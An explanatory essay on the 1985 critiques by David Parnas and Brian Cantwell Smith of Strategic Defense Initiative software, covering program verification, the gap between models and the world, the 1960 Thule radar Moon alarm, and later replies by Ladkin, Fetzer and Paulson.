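# The 1985 critiques of missile defence software and what they imply for safety proofs about AI world models

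## What was the missile defence software meant to do?

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which newspapers called "Star Wars", was an American research programme of the 1980s into ways of shooting down nuclear missiles in flight. Any such defence would have depended on an enormous amount of software. Two papers by computer scientists in the summer of 1985, David Parnas's *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* and Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Limits of Correctness*, gave different reasons why nobody could ever be confident that such software would work. Their doubts also bear on recent proposals to prove AI systems safe relative to a mathematical model of their surroundings.

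### The request of March 1983

On 23 March 1983 President Ronald Reagan made a televised speech about the threat of Soviet nuclear missiles. The United States then had almost no defence against a missile attack and relied on deterring one by threatening to retaliate. A 1972 treaty with the Soviet Union kept both sides' defences against ballistic missiles to a minimum. Reagan asked whether the United States could instead destroy the missiles before they landed, and he called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Study teams began work that summer, and in 1984 the Department of Defense set up the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization to run the research.

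Officials never quite settled how good the shield had to be. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985), a study for Congress, the programme did not appear to aim at protecting the whole population against a determined Soviet effort, even if listeners had understood the speech that way. Officials planned to do research first and decide in the early or mid-1990s whether to develop a system, with any deployment near the end of the century and negotiated cuts in missiles alongside it. By 1988 the organisation was planning three stages. The first would only make Soviet planners less sure of the outcome of an attack, and eliminating the missile threat had moved to the third.

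A defence that stops 90 percent of 10,000 warheads lets 1,000 through, and one that stops 99.9 percent lets 10 through. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that, for cities, this hundredfold difference could decide whether a civilisation survives. Parnas took the President at his word and asked whether anyone could have extremely high confidence in the software. People who wanted only to complicate a Soviet attack could settle for less, and this difference in aims explains some of the later quarrel.

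### Half an hour in three phases

A ballistic missile burns its engines only at the start of its flight. Its payload then coasts along a path determined by gravity and the initial push. The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985), a report by a Pentagon advisory panel on computing, describes the flight for lay readers.

During the boost phase, which lasts several minutes, the rocket gives off so much energy that sensors can find it easily, and it is a large, fragile target. Once the engines stop, the missile releases a "bus", a small vehicle carrying about ten reentry vehicles, each containing a warhead. The bus releases each reentry vehicle on a slightly different path, and the panel expected future buses to release decoys as well. The warheads and decoys then coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes in the midcourse phase. The terminal phase begins when they re-enter the atmosphere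 and may last as little as 40 seconds. A missile launched from a submarine might have almost no midcourse phase, so the defence would lose the longest period it has to work in.

The basic plan was to have at least one tier of defence for each phase, each with its own sensors to find targets and weapons to destroy them. The likely weapon for the terminal phase was a fast ground-based rocket. Weapons for the boost phase had to be within reach of any launch site in the world at any moment, so they had to be in orbit. The panel assumed a useful range of about 2,000 kilometres for each orbiting platform, whether it fired projectiles or beams.

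Early interception was attractive because one hit on a rising missile stopped everything it carried. A missile that got past the first tier could release many warheads and decoys. In space there is no air to slow light objects more than heavy ones, so a cheap decoy can travel alongside a real warhead for most of the flight. The atmosphere eventually separates the two, but by then the defence may have well under a minute left. The software therefore had to tell warheads from decoys in midcourse to avoid wasting weapons. Adams, an Air Force captain, described the scale of the task in a 1990 master's thesis, *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*: thousands of launches, tens of thousands of warheads and hundreds of thousands of decoys, all within about 30 minutes.

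### Battle management

The software, called battle management, would combine the sensor data, identify and track the targets, assign weapons to them and check the results across the whole defence. For a single missile, a satellite would first pick up the heat of the launch. The software would have to recognise the signal as an attack, work out where the missile came from and where it was probably going, and predict its path accurately enough to aim at it. It would then have to choose a weapon platform that was within range and not already assigned to another target, and direct the shot.

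The software must then judge whether the shot succeeded, which the planners called kill assessment. This is hard because some of the proposed beam weapons would have wrecked a missile's electronics without leaving visible damage. If the missile survives, the software must assign another weapon or pass the target on to the next tier. It has to do the same for every other object in the sky at the same time, while the enemy attacks the satellites and communication links it depends on.

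Individual sensors and weapons would have needed large programs of their own, but the 1985 argument was mostly about the software that would coordinate them. The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988), a second study for Congress, explains why. If every radar of one type failed at once, other kinds of sensor might make up for the loss, but nothing could compensate for a collapse of battle management, the coordinating software, because it was meant to organise the recovery. People would also have little time to step in.

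### Ten million lines

The first official assessment of this software came from a study team that the administration appointed after Reagan's speech, chaired by James C. Fletcher. The fifth volume of the team's report, which some sources date to October 1983 and others to February 1984, covered battle management, communications and data processing. Its main conclusion was that specifying, producing, testing and maintaining the software would be a task that "far exceeds in complexity and difficulty" anything yet achieved in civil or military systems. The team reached this conclusion two years before Parnas or Smith wrote about the subject.

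Smith cited the Fletcher volume's estimate that the software would need at least ten million lines of code, a line being roughly one written statement in a programming language. This became the best-known number in the debate. By 1990, Adams reported, some analysts had raised the figure to more than 40 million. According to Smith, the programs that researchers could prove correct in 1985 had several hundred lines at most. The Navy's Aegis system, which directs a warship's weapons, had about two million instructions, which aren't quite the same unit as lines because one line of code may turn into several machine instructions.

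These numbers are rough, and ten million lines is best read as "several times larger than anything comparable". Nobody had a design from which to count lines. As late as 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment could find no clear statement of what the battle management software was required to do, and the requirements would have changed with the choice of weapons, Soviet countermeasures and whether the system was to defend cities or missile silos. Smith and the Office both warned that length is also a poor guide to difficulty, since a short program can be much harder to write than a long one.

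### Five terms and a milk round

The dispute depends on a few technical terms. Smith explained two of them with the example of a dairy that delivers milk to shops, and this report uses the same example to explain the others.

A specification is a formal statement of what a program must do, not how it must do it. The dairy's specification might require one delivery to each shop and the shortest possible total distance. A program is the list of steps that gets the job done. The dairy's might begin with "drive four blocks north, turn right, stop at the grocer's on the corner and drop off the milk", and continue like this to the last shop.

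A proof of correctness is a mathematical proof that every run of a program satisfies its specification, given stated assumptions. In the dairy example, someone would use the street map to prove that a driver who follows the directions visits each shop exactly once, and that no other route is shorter. The street map is a model, a simplified description of part of the world that includes streets and distances but probably not roadworks.

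A test runs the program. The dairy sends out a driver with the directions and sees whether the milk arrives. A realistic test tries the whole system under the conditions in which it must work, so the van should carry a full load and set out in the morning traffic. A simulation replaces those conditions with a model. The dairy might trace the route on a computer, using distances and traffic that somebody typed in beforehand. It can easily repeat this a thousand times, but it doesn't drive the van on the actual route.

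Proofs appealed to computer scientists because tests can cover only a small fraction of the possible cases. The Office of Technology Assessment repeated a calculation by the software engineer John Shore about the small program that adds two eight-digit numbers on a pocket calculator. Testing every possible case, at one per second, would take about 1.3 billion years. Testers therefore try a sample and hope it is representative, whereas a successful proof covers every case.

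Research on such proofs, known as program verification, began in the 1960s. Smith wrote in 1985 that the Defense Department had spent many millions of dollars on it over ten years, and that General Electric was hoping to prove the programs in its washing machines free of bugs. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had already argued, in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by discussing, reusing and reworking its proof, and that verification was "bound to fail" because nobody would do this for the long, unreadable proofs of programs. They doubted that such proofs could give anyone confidence, whereas Smith would question what even a flawless proof establishes.

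### The summer of 1985

In 1985 the SDI organisation set up a Panel on Computing in Support of Battle Management to identify the computer science problems that stood in the way of an effective missile defence. The panel had nine scientists, paid $1,000 a day, according to Mohr's (1985) New York Times report, *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*.

One of the nine was David Parnas, a professor at the University of Victoria in British Columbia. He had spent more than 20 years on research in software engineering, over eight of them on software for military aircraft. He held secret clearances and was still a consultant to the Navy. He resigned on 28 June 1985. His resignation letter came with eight short essays on why the software would not be trustworthy. He told Mohr that he had no objection to weapons development in general, and that he had reached this conclusion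 after attending the panel's first meeting and thinking the problem over. *American Scientist* printed the essays that autumn, and the *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computing journal, reprinted them in December.

The rest of the panel continued without him. It met for 17 days over the summer and took the name Eastport Study Group. In December it reported that the software was feasible, provided that its designers developed it together with the architecture of the whole defence. Richard Lipton, one of the three critics of 1979, was a member.

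On the day Parnas resigned, a congress of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War opened in Budapest. Smith had prepared his paper for its symposium on unintentional nuclear war. He worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, California, and taught philosophy at Stanford. He also belonged to Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, an association of computer scientists worried about the growing role of computers in nuclear weapons. His audience was not technical, and SDI was only one of his examples. He asked whether people could sleep more easily if programmers proved that all the computer systems controlling nuclear weapons were correct.

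Smith argued that a proof of correctness can show only that a program is correct relative to a model of the world, not that the model fits the world in which the program will act. Parnas argued that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions before the one battle it was meant for, and that without such a test nobody would have good reason to trust it.

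## What does a proof of correctness leave out?

Smith's argument starts from how people build programs. A designer first needs a model of the world, and so has to decide which features to include. Smith gave the example of a hospital system that administers drugs. Its designers need a rule for how quickly a patient absorbs a drug, which might depend on body weight alone or on weight, age and sex, but they can ignore the patient's taste in music. People who design toasters also work from models, but designers of computer systems write the model into the machine as rules and data, and the program has nothing else to work on.

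Models have to leave things out, or they would be as unmanageable as the world. It is hard to know which omissions are safe. Many traffic lights rely on metal detectors buried under the road and often fail to respond to a bicycle because it contains too little metal. At one junction, the designers had assumed faster traffic, and Smith saw a tractor still halfway across when the light for the other road turned green.

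Actions, on the other hand, take place in the real world, with nothing left out. A program may use a simplified model of a junction, but it switches the lights at a real one, which tractors also use. Computers also land aircraft, give drugs and control radars. Smith thought one of the most important facts about computers was that "we plug them in". From then on they affect whatever is there, including the things their designers ignored.

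A proof of correctness can't repair omissions in the model, because programmers write both the specification and the program in the model's terms. If the model has no bicycles, neither text can mention them, and comparing the two won't reveal the omission. A proof shows only that two formal descriptions agree, so Smith wanted computer scientists to call this relative consistency. He thought that calling it correctness was "somewhere between misleading and immoral".

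### Computer, model and world

Smith drew a diagram with the computer on the left, the world on the right and the model between them. Proofs of correctness concern the link between the computer and the model. Program verification grew out of model theory, a precise branch of logic that, despite its name, covers only how descriptions and programs correspond to a model. Smith wrote that "we have no theory" of the link between the model and the world.

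He gave two main reasons. Logicians had developed most of their formal techniques for mathematics and physics, and mathematics is already about abstract structures, so the question of fit hardly comes up there. Scholars also disagreed about what a theory of fit would look like and whether it could be formal at all.

Engineers routinely check particular models against measurements, but they have no general methods for proving a model adequate, like those for proving that a program meets its specification.

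### Fourteen is one times fourteen

A program can be proved correct and still not do what people wanted, either because the specification doesn't express their intention or because the model doesn't fit the world. Smith illustrated the first problem with plain arithmetic, where a mismatch between model and world can't be the cause.

Suppose a programmer wants to split a number into factors and writes a specification that says, given a number C, to produce numbers A and B such that A × B = C. The program tries pairs until one works, and someone proves that it meets the specification. The programmer then enters 14, expecting 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14. The program will always return 1 and C. The proof is correct, but the programmer forgot to specify that the factors must be numbers other than 1 and C.

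The obvious fix is to require that neither A nor B equals 1. Smith pointed out that the program could then return −1 and −14, which also multiply to 14. Requiring both numbers to be greater than 1 rules that out, but it leaves prime numbers such as 13 with no valid answer, so no program can meet the specification for every input until the specification covers primes too.

A careful programmer could finish this list of repairs in an afternoon, because whole numbers present few unexpected cases of this kind and one person knows what the program is for. In a weapons system, it is less clear whose intention counts. Smith imagined a chain that begins with a people who want peace. Their President takes this to mean a strong defence, the Defense Department takes that to mean nuclear weapons, and the designers ask for systems to monitor radar signals. At the end of the chain, a technician writes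 a program that responds to the difference between two volts and four volts on a wire, and it may do exactly what the technician intended.

Human operators add to the problem because nobody can prove much about what they will do. Designers are therefore tempted to specify only the machine's internal actions. They can then prove that the system will raise the voltage on a certain line, when the public would rather have a proof that it will launch a missile only if the attack is real.

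### The Moon over Thule

Smith illustrated the gap between model and world with a false alarm. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) was a chain of large radars that watched for Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. Its first station, at Thule in Greenland, became operational on 1 October 1960. According to Ray's official Air Force account, *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, the rising Moon set off a level-five alarm, then the highest level, four days later at the North American air defence command (NORAD) in Colorado Springs. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) adds that the signals indicated an attack with 99.9 percent certainty.

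The date of the alarm is not quite settled. *Radars for the Detection and Tracking of Ballistic Missiles, Satellites, and Planets* (Stone and Banner, 2000) gives it as 6 September, but also places the alarm in the station's initial operating phase, which fits October better.

A radar finds an object's distance by timing the echo of a radio pulse. If the delay is *t* and the speed of light is *c*, the distance is *ct*/2, because the pulse travels there and back. The system was required to detect objects up to 4,800 kilometres away, and an echo from that distance returns in about 0.03 seconds. The Moon is about 384,400 kilometres away, so its echo takes nearly 2.6 seconds. By then the radar has sent many more pulses, and a receiver that times every echo from the latest pulse will place the Moon far too close.

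Suppose the radar sends 30 pulses a second. The echo of one pulse from the Moon arrives after another 76 pulses have gone out, about 0.029 seconds after the last of them. If the radar times the echo from that last pulse, it appears to come from an object 4,400 kilometres away, well within the range where the radar was looking for missiles.

This fits the report in Time's *Reaching for the Moon* that the echoes looked exactly like those of much nearer missiles. It also fits the repair that Stone and Banner describe. A team from Lincoln Laboratory, which had helped to design the radars, proposed changing the operating frequency about every two seconds. A missile's echo normally returns before the change, but the Moon's always returns after it, when the receiver is tuned to a different frequency. The delay had always distinguished the Moon from a missile, but the original processing didn't use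 it.

McManus (1996), a technician who worked at Thule, told the story differently in *BMEWS*, writing that the angles, speeds and frequency shifts of the echoes did not match those of a real threat, and that the number of echoes overwhelmed the computers. The Moon's timing gives this account some support. The radar swept two fan-shaped beams, one above the other, and Ray reports that the Moon entered the upper beam 20 minutes after the lower. At a distance of 3,000 kilometres the beams are about 180 kilometres apart, and a missile climbing at three kilometres a second would cover that in about a minute.

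But McManus came to Thule with the crew of a later radar and was probably repeating what colleagues had told him. He also says staff shut the doors of Cheyenne Mountain, whereas Ray places the command centre of the time in a building at Ent Air Force Base. According to Stone and Banner, the main contractor proposed a test based on the lowest point of an object's orbit, which removed most but not all of the Moon alarms. This suggests that some of the echoes did yield paths like a missile's.

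On either account, the designers had assumed something false about echoes. They knew false alarms were a risk. Ray notes that in 1957 the Air Force required the system to reject those caused by meteors and atmospheric phenomena. The Moon was not on the list, although radar engineers had known for years that it returns echoes. Project Diana's *The Moonbounce Zeitgeist* recounts that an American team first bounced radar off it on 10 January 1946.

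Cost-cutting contributed to the false alarm at Thule, along with a failure of imagination. The original plan included tracking radars, partly to reduce false alarms, but the Air Force had postponed them to save money. Smith's main point still holds, because the software did what its designers had specified and the error was in their assumptions about the sky.

### A specification that the Moon satisfies

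Nobody had written a formal specification for the Thule software, but a toy version shows what a proof would have been worth. Let *t* be the time in seconds between the latest pulse and an echo, and let *d* = 150,000 × *t*, which gives the distance in kilometres. The specification is:

> The alarm is on exactly when some echo has kept *d* at or below 4,800 for at least ten seconds.

The ten-second requirement is meant to screen out meteors. For every echo, the program calculates *d* and tracks how long it has stayed at or below 4,800. If any echo has reached ten seconds, the program switches the alarm on, and otherwise it switches the alarm off. The proof takes two lines, which show that the alarm is switched on if such an echo exists and off if none does.

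When the Moon rises, with 30 pulses a second, *d* is about 4,400 and stays near that value while the Moon is in the beam. After ten seconds the alarm goes on, as the specification requires.

This specification is about echoes, but the Air Force cared about objects in the sky. A specification about objects could require the alarm to be on exactly when an object other than a meteor has been within 4,800 kilometres for ten seconds. The old proof doesn't show that the program meets this specification. To repair the proof, the programmer has to add assumptions that connect echoes with objects, including that every echo comes from the latest pulse. The new theorem is that the program meets its specification if these assumptions hold. The theorem was still true on 5 October 1960, but it gave no assurance that night because one of the assumptions was false.

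The second version is still an improvement because it states the assumption about pulses, so a reviewer might ask whether anything is big enough to return an echo from much farther away. Smith agreed that attempts at proof often reveal muddled thinking in this way. He also wrote that there was no reason to believe a proof would have exposed the problem with the Moon, but that seems a little too strong. It might have done so if the right person had read the list of assumptions, although the proof itself would not have tested them.

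### Specifying a refrigerator

The designers could not have solved this problem simply by writing a longer list. Smith asked his audience to imagine ordering a refrigerator under a contract so precise that they would be happy with anything that met it. The contract might require an inside temperature of 3 to 6 degrees Celsius, a volume of half a cubic metre, a power use of no more than 200 watts and a manufacturing cost below $100.

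A cold plastic bag could meet those terms, and so could a refrigerator that weighs more than a ton or fires projectiles at whoever opens the door. The buyer can add a clause against each of these, but only after thinking of it. Ordinary contracts work because both sides share common sense that neither has written down. A formal proof can't draw on that common sense unless someone states it explicitly.

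The same contract is also too strict, because it makes no exception for misuse. A customer might put a running toaster inside the refrigerator and complain about the temperature, or turn the refrigerator upside down, spin it at 10,000 revolutions a minute or unplug it. Any sensible person would blame the customer. But a specification that excluded these cases would have to define proper use, which means modelling the kitchen as well as the refrigerator. Each new clause describes more of the surroundings, and that description will also leave things out.

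The obvious fix at Thule, a new clause telling the software to ignore echoes from the Moon's direction, could also have made it ignore a missile from that direction. The frequency change avoided this problem and stopped the Moon alarms, though later false alarms had other causes. Smith thought some subjects were less hopeless than others. He borrowed from the computer scientist Terry Winograd the idea of a "systematic domain", where people can define the relevant objects and relationships clearly in advance. Warehouse stock and the flight paths of aircraft approaching an airport come close to this, but negotiations between enemies don't. Parnas doubted that SDI's programmers would ever have a specification they could trust.

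Simulation doesn't solve this problem either. It may expose many mistakes in the program, but Smith objected that it tests only the link between the computer and the model, because the simulated world is also a model. A simulation written at Thule in 1959 would presumably have contained missiles and meteors. If the people who wrote it had believed that echoes always come from the latest pulse, the software would have passed the simulated test.

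Engineers can make a simulation a little more realistic by feeding in recordings from real sensors, or have a separate team write it in the hope that they will make different mistakes. Testing with a recording made at moonrise would have revealed the problem at Thule. But recordings cover only conditions that have already occurred, and nobody had a recording of a full-scale nuclear attack.

### Ladkin's reply

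Smith called proofs "very useful" but described them as, at best, added insurance on top of experience in real use. He objected to people taking a proof as grounds for confidence that a system will do what they want. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist who studied accidents involving computer-controlled aircraft, still thought Smith had gone too far.

Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, denied that every program rests on a model in Smith's sense, though some do. A small aircraft in a wind tunnel is a stand-in for a large one, but it has its own weight and materials, so the engineer has to ask how far the two behave alike. The statement that a bowl holds five oranges is a truth rather than a stand-in for something else, and arithmetic applied to it yields further truths. Smith had written that all abstraction does "a certain amount of violence" to its subject. Ladkin answered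 that "my jacket is red" is no less true for leaving out the buttons.

Ladkin concludes that some systems can be proved to do what people want. The requirement for a program that finds the greatest common divisor of two small whole numbers is itself mathematical, so no gap remains between the requirement and the world. The chip may still break, but the designer can allow for that by specifying that either the hardware has failed or the answer is right. The specification can cover an operator's duties in a similar way, by stating that if the crew follow the manual, the aircraft will behave as described.

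This defeats Smith's argument as a claim about all programs, though Smith had already set mathematics apart as a subject where fit is "relatively unproblematic". It is a much weaker objection in the case of missile defence, because Ladkin accepted that for systems like the drug dispenser and the early-warning radar, it may be impossible to establish precisely that the system matches its users' intentions. His clauses about hardware and crews are good practice, but they settle who is responsible for a failure and don't prevent it.

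The red jacket example is also a poor guide to alarms. A speaker can ignore the jacket's buttons because they don't affect its colour. An alarm rule assumes that nothing harmless in the sky will produce the same echo as a missile, and a single overlooked object can make that assumption false.

Ladkin also raised a more philosophical objection: if designers had access to the world only through models, they could never find out whether a model fits, because they would have nothing to compare it with. Bishop Berkeley raised the same difficulty in the 18th century for the view, usually attributed to John Locke, that people perceive only their ideas of things. If designers do have some other access to the world, Ladkin argued, they can sometimes describe the world directly in the specification, without the model.

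Ladkin is right that people can compare models with the world, as Smith had already said. In Smith's account, people learn how good a model was by acting on it, provided that they can sense the result, revise the model and survive the mistake. The engineers at Thule learned about the Moon this way, but only after the alarm. Ladkin's argument gives no assurance that designers will learn what they need to know in time.

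### Fetzer's machine

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer published an attack on program verification that is easy to confuse with Smith's. *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, a 1989 column for mathematicians by the logician Jon Barwise, describes the argument and the outraged letters it drew. Fetzer held that mathematical proof gives certainty only about abstract things. He argued that a running program is part of a physical machine, and that people can know how the machine will behave only from evidence, which is never conclusive. He concluded that nobody can prove how an actual computer will behave.

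Fetzer was concerned with the machine and Smith mostly with its surroundings. This matters because the two are not equally hard to model. Three verification researchers replied to Fetzer that a physical logic gate behaves so much like its mathematical counterpart that the difference hardly matters. Barwise largely agreed. He thought the available models of computers were better than most in applied mathematics, and that a genuine proof was usually a reliable sign that the program would run as intended.

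He was much less comfortable about the world outside the machine, and he cited Smith on this point. A proof that the whole system will do its job needs a reliable model of its users and surroundings, and many faults come from situations nobody foresaw. Modelling a computer, or even the solar system, was "a piece of cake" by comparison.

Barwise blamed much of the quarrel on what he called the Fallacy of Identification, which is to forget the difference between a model and the thing it describes. An example came up in his own column. He quoted Tony Hoare, one of the founders of program verification, as saying in 1969 that people can work out all the consequences of running a program by pure deduction from its text. A reader, the mathematician Richard Dudley, pointed out that Barwise had dropped Hoare's phrase "in any given environment". Barwise replied that the word "environment" was ambiguous.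 It could mean the physical surroundings or a mathematical object that represents them, and deduction is enough only for the mathematical object.

In 2025, the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson returned to the argument in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*. He observed that all applied mathematics works through models. Newton's laws are false of electrons and black holes, but they are accurate enough to land people on the Moon. He thought Fetzer's objection worked only against someone who claimed that verification makes testing unnecessary.

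He gave the example of seL4, an operating system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's basic resources) whose functions researchers have fully verified. Its developers still test code that the proof assumes is correct, how fast the kernel runs, and how it works with other software. They also test whether the commands it offers to other programs are the ones people intended, which is Smith's factoring problem again.

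Paulson's answer to Fetzer is convincing, and it suggests how to judge Smith's argument too. A proof can't give certainty about a physical system, but this isn't very troubling, because calculations about bridges can't either. Engineers trust those calculations because they have compared the underlying models with a great many real bridges. Smith's argument is strongest where no such record exists. Paulson could point to tests that cover what the proof of seL4 leaves out, but Smith was writing about missile defence software that he hoped would never be tried in its real setting. Parnas made the lack of such a trial central to his case.

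Smith's dislike of the word "correct" matters because his lay audience could easily have taken "proved correct" as a promise that the system would work. Specialists already knew that a program proved correct might not do what people intended, and Ladkin thought the meaning of "verification" was a matter for committee meetings. The phrase "consistent with its specification" would at least have prompted lay readers to ask who wrote the specification.

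### Human judgement

Smith acknowledged that most of his argument also applies to people. They too think with partial models, and even the most intelligent person has to leave things out. He told his audience that if they were uneasy about a computer having a few seconds to decide whether to annihilate Europe, they should be uneasy about a person having the same few seconds, for much the same reasons.

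The events of the Thule alarm support him. Neither the software's designers nor the people involved that night had expected the Moon. Ray writes that NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false because the system had not predicted any impacts. In Stone and Banner's version, an Air Force captain at the radar site asked for time to check, switched off the transmitter for that sector and saw the echoes stop. Time credits an engineer named Brainerd Holmes, who got out of bed in New Jersey and worked out the cause over the telephone. Smith mentions that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York, which made it an odd time for a Soviet attack. Wright notes that the accounts also disagree about whether the mood was calm or close to panic.

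In each version, people had enough time to draw on facts that were not in the radar's model of the sky, such as Khrushchev's travels or the effect of switching off a transmitter. But the same habits of judgement might have misled them if, for example, there had been a political crisis and the predicted impact had been plausible.

Smith thought that societies already judge people by their reliability rather than their correctness. People expect a reliable person to notice when instructions no longer fit. Armies, for example, can punish a soldier who carries out an atrocity under orders. Programs, too, usually earn trust through long use, during which they sometimes fail.

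In 1985 Smith judged artificial intelligence to be about as far from that kind of responsibility "as mosquitos are from flying to the moon". His argument doesn't depend on that estimate, because even a responsible machine would have to reason from partial models, as responsible people do. He suggested that arms negotiators look for ways to slow weapons systems down. SDI would have required the opposite, since its first tier had only a few minutes to act.

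## Why did David Parnas say the software could never be trusted?

Parnas's argument depends on the particular conditions of missile defence, where the software would have to work in its first battle. Smith's argument applies more broadly, to any program that acts on the world, even one that people can run and correct for years. In seven of his eight essays, Parnas explained why software fails so often and why none of the remedies then on offer would make this software trustworthy. In the last, he complained about how the Pentagon chose which research to fund.

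### Surprises between the tests

People expect a bridge to stand, but they expect software to have bugs, and it often comes with a written disclaimer instead of a warranty. Parnas thought much of the cause was mathematical. He didn't blame bad programmers, because the best in the world had the same trouble.

Engineers can describe most traditional products with continuous functions, so a small change in input produces a correspondingly small change in output. If a beam bends two centimetres under 10 tonnes and four centimetres under 20, it will bend about three centimetres under 15, provided all these loads are within its normal range. An engineer can therefore test a few loads and estimate how far the beam will bend under any load between them.

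A small change in a program's input can cause a large change in its output. Suppose a program stores the number of objects it is tracking in a common 16-bit format whose largest value is 32,767. It counts correctly up to that number, but when one more object appears, the count may become −32,768. Tests with 10,000 and 30,000 objects would both pass without revealing the failure.

Nobody can test every state the software could be in. A program that holds only ten 32-bit numbers has about 2 × 10⁹⁶ possible states. Computer chips also have an enormous number of states, but they consist largely of copies of a few small circuits, which engineers can test completely. Programmers seldom have a reason to build software in this repetitive way.

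Many researchers hoped that engineers could use logic to analyse software, as they use continuous mathematics to analyse beams. Parnas thought this might eventually be possible, but in 1985 the formulas that described a program were often harder to understand than the program itself.

This is why a successful test means less for software than for a beam. But by 1985 people already relied on software to switch telephone calls and fly military aircraft, so Parnas also had to show what made missile defence software different.

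### Six characteristics of the battle

Parnas listed six characteristics of the battle management software and drew a consequence from each. The first was that nobody could know for certain before the battle how the enemy's missiles would behave or what the decoys would look like. Programmers have to assume something about both to write software that aims weapons, because they use those assumptions to decide how often a sensor should take a reading and which signals to discard as noise. Parnas expected "subtle but fatal errors" if the enemy had changed its weapons by the day of the battle.

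Herbert Lin, a research fellow at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a similar case that December in his Scientific American article, *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense*. He added that the programmers would have to decide what counted as a target. As Adams summarises the article, the software would need some way to tell a Soviet missile from another country's, and a rule for what to do about a Soviet missile heading for East Germany.

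The programmers also couldn't predict which computers, sensors and communication links would survive an attack. Engineers knew how to build "fail-soft" systems, which lose some performance when a part breaks but keep working. Parnas had seen these succeed only under four conditions: past experience showed which failures to expect, failures were rare and independent of each other, the system had capacity to spare, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm. He thought missile defence would meet none of them.

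Martin Moore, a software analyst at an Air Force base, showed how much the condition about independence matters with an example in *RISKS-1.10* (1985), an issue of Neumann's online forum on the dangers of computers. Lin had criticised Moore's earlier calculation for assuming that weapon platforms would fail independently. Moore then imagined 100 platforms and a new Soviet method of avoiding detection that had already fooled one of them. If the method had a 90 percent chance of fooling each of the others, the chance that at least 20 of the 100 would respond correctly was less than 0.2 percent. This is a common-mode failure, in which one fault makes many supposedly independent parts fail together. Spare platforms don't help much if they share the fault, and Parnas made the same point about design errors when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in December 1985.

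Nobody could test the system under realistic conditions before using it. The Boston Globe, quoted in Neumann's digest *RISKS-1.2* (1985), wrote that a realistic test would require a practice nuclear war, and that perfecting the system would require a series of them. By comparison, even a minor change to a military aircraft's software required extensive ground tests and then flights in near-battle conditions, and bugs still turned up in battle.

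When other military software failed in the field, programmers could usually fix it. Parnas described helicopters carrying programmers to Navy ships, and debugging notes covering the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam. A war fought by a missile defence system would last 30 to 90 minutes, leaving little time for anyone to intervene and none to find a fault, correct it and send out a new version.

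Parnas also saw no way to calculate the heaviest computing load the software might face. The software would have to finish its calculations by fixed deadlines, and engineers normally ensure this by working out the heaviest possible load and building a schedule for it into the program. If following one object takes a thousandth of a second of computing every second, one processor can follow 1,000 objects, and 300,000 objects need 300 processors. But the enemy would decide how many decoys to release, and would be destroying processors at the same time.

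Lin gave an example of a heavier load exposing a weakness. The World Wide Military Command and Control System network carried messages well enough in routine operation, but its performance fell sharply when more regional centres joined during an exercise.

Finally, the software would have to connect many sensors and weapons, most of which would need large programs of their own. Different teams would keep changing these programs, and new weapons would arrive after the system was in orbit. Parnas wrote that difficulty grows with a system's size, the number of parts that people can change separately and the number of connections between them.

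Jim Horning, a computer scientist, made a similar point when he visited the SDI panel on 13 August 1985. He said that, in his experience, a new set of problems dominated each time software became ten times larger, so no number of experiments with million-line programs could guarantee success with ten million lines. He reported, also in Neumann's digest, that this observation surprised the panel.

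Other systems share several of these difficulties. Bowyer's *"Star Wars" Revisited* (2002), a guide to teaching the dispute to computing students, compares SDI with a chess program, a telephone exchange, the space shuttle, a nuclear power plant and a fighter jet. The comparison covers six sources of difficulty, including tight deadlines, an intelligent adversary and computers that must coordinate over a distance, and only SDI has all six. The fighter comes closest, but pilots can fly it against other aircraft in peacetime and report what went wrong.

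### The argument in five lines

Parnas left his case spread over several essays, but its core comes to something like this:

1. To make nuclear missiles obsolete, people need extremely high confidence that the defence's software will work in its first battle.
2. Large software earns such confidence only through use under realistic conditions and repair of the faults that turn up.
3. Nobody can put this software through realistic conditions before that battle.
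4. The battle will be too short for anyone to repair the software while it lasts.
5. So nobody will have good reason for extremely high confidence that the software will work in its first battle.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Hardly anyone could dispute that a full nuclear attack is impossible to rehearse, or that half an hour is too short for debugging. The standard of confidence in the first line comes from Parnas's reading of Reagan's speech, and supporters with more modest aims rejected it. The argument depends most on the claim that large software becomes trustworthy only through use and repair. The essays on programming methods, proofs and artificial intelligence (AI) defend that claim by arguing that none of these can replace use and repair.

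In his reconstruction of the argument, Bowyer adds the premise that nobody can know the right specification, because it depends on what an intelligent enemy will do. He suggests that this premise could be enough on its own, since nobody can know that the software does what it should without knowing what it should do.

An unknown enemy doesn't seem to be enough, by itself, to rule out trust in the software. The designers of fighter aircraft can't know the enemy's tactics either, but air forces have some justified trust in their aircraft because they correct the software between encounters. An unknown enemy is a much bigger problem when there will be only one encounter. Not knowing the enemy's tactics also means that even a practice nuclear war would have left doubts, since it would have tested the software against only one kind of attack.

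Bowyer also notes that Parnas said his argument did not depend on the program's size. Even a program of one million lines, rather than ten million, would have been far too large to trust without realistic use.

### What Parnas did not claim

Parnas concluded that nobody could be justified in trusting the software, not that it would contain a fatal error. A team might have written perfect software, but nobody could have known that it was perfect.

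Some well-informed people misunderstood Parnas's argument. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, complained in August 1985 that no accepted principle of computer science showed that a particular program could not be "written and debugged". In a reply printed in Neumann's digest, Parnas accused McCarthy of criticising something he hadn't read. Parnas wrote that he was making the "much weaker and safer" claim that people would have no way of knowing whether the bugs were gone. Twenty years later, Halpern (2005), in *Buggy Software and Missile Defense*, still described the critics as saying that missile defence needed an unattainable degree of software perfection.

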